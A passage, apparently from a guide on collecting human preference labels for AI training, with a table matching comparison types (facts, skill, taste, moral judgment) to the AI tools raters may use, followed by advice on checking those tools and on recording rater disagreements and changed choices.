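| Facts | Which answer gives the right date? | Search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict |
| Skill | Which program works? | Tools that run code or check calculations |
| Taste | Which reply has the better tone? | None, except translation that the rater needs |
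| Moral judgment | Which answer treats both sides fairly? | None, with a supervised sample |

When judgments depend on facts or skill, the developer should test the tools on questions with known answers. If a model is reliably better than raters at some of these questions, the developer can buy its labels directly and send the rest to people, as Jain and colleagues did. Raters who judge code or proofs also need enough knowledge to notice when a tool is wrong.

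For questions of taste and moral judgment, the developer wants to know what people think, so a more accurate chatbot doesn't solve the problem. Raters could still use AI to tidy up their rationales once their choices are final. The developer should keep ties and disagreements in the data.

Many comparisons mix these types. Two answers to a medical question may differ in the dose they recommend and in how gently they deliver bad news. The developer could first ask which answer the rater prefers overall, then show evidence about the dose and let the rater change their choice. The developer should save both labels and the reason for any change.
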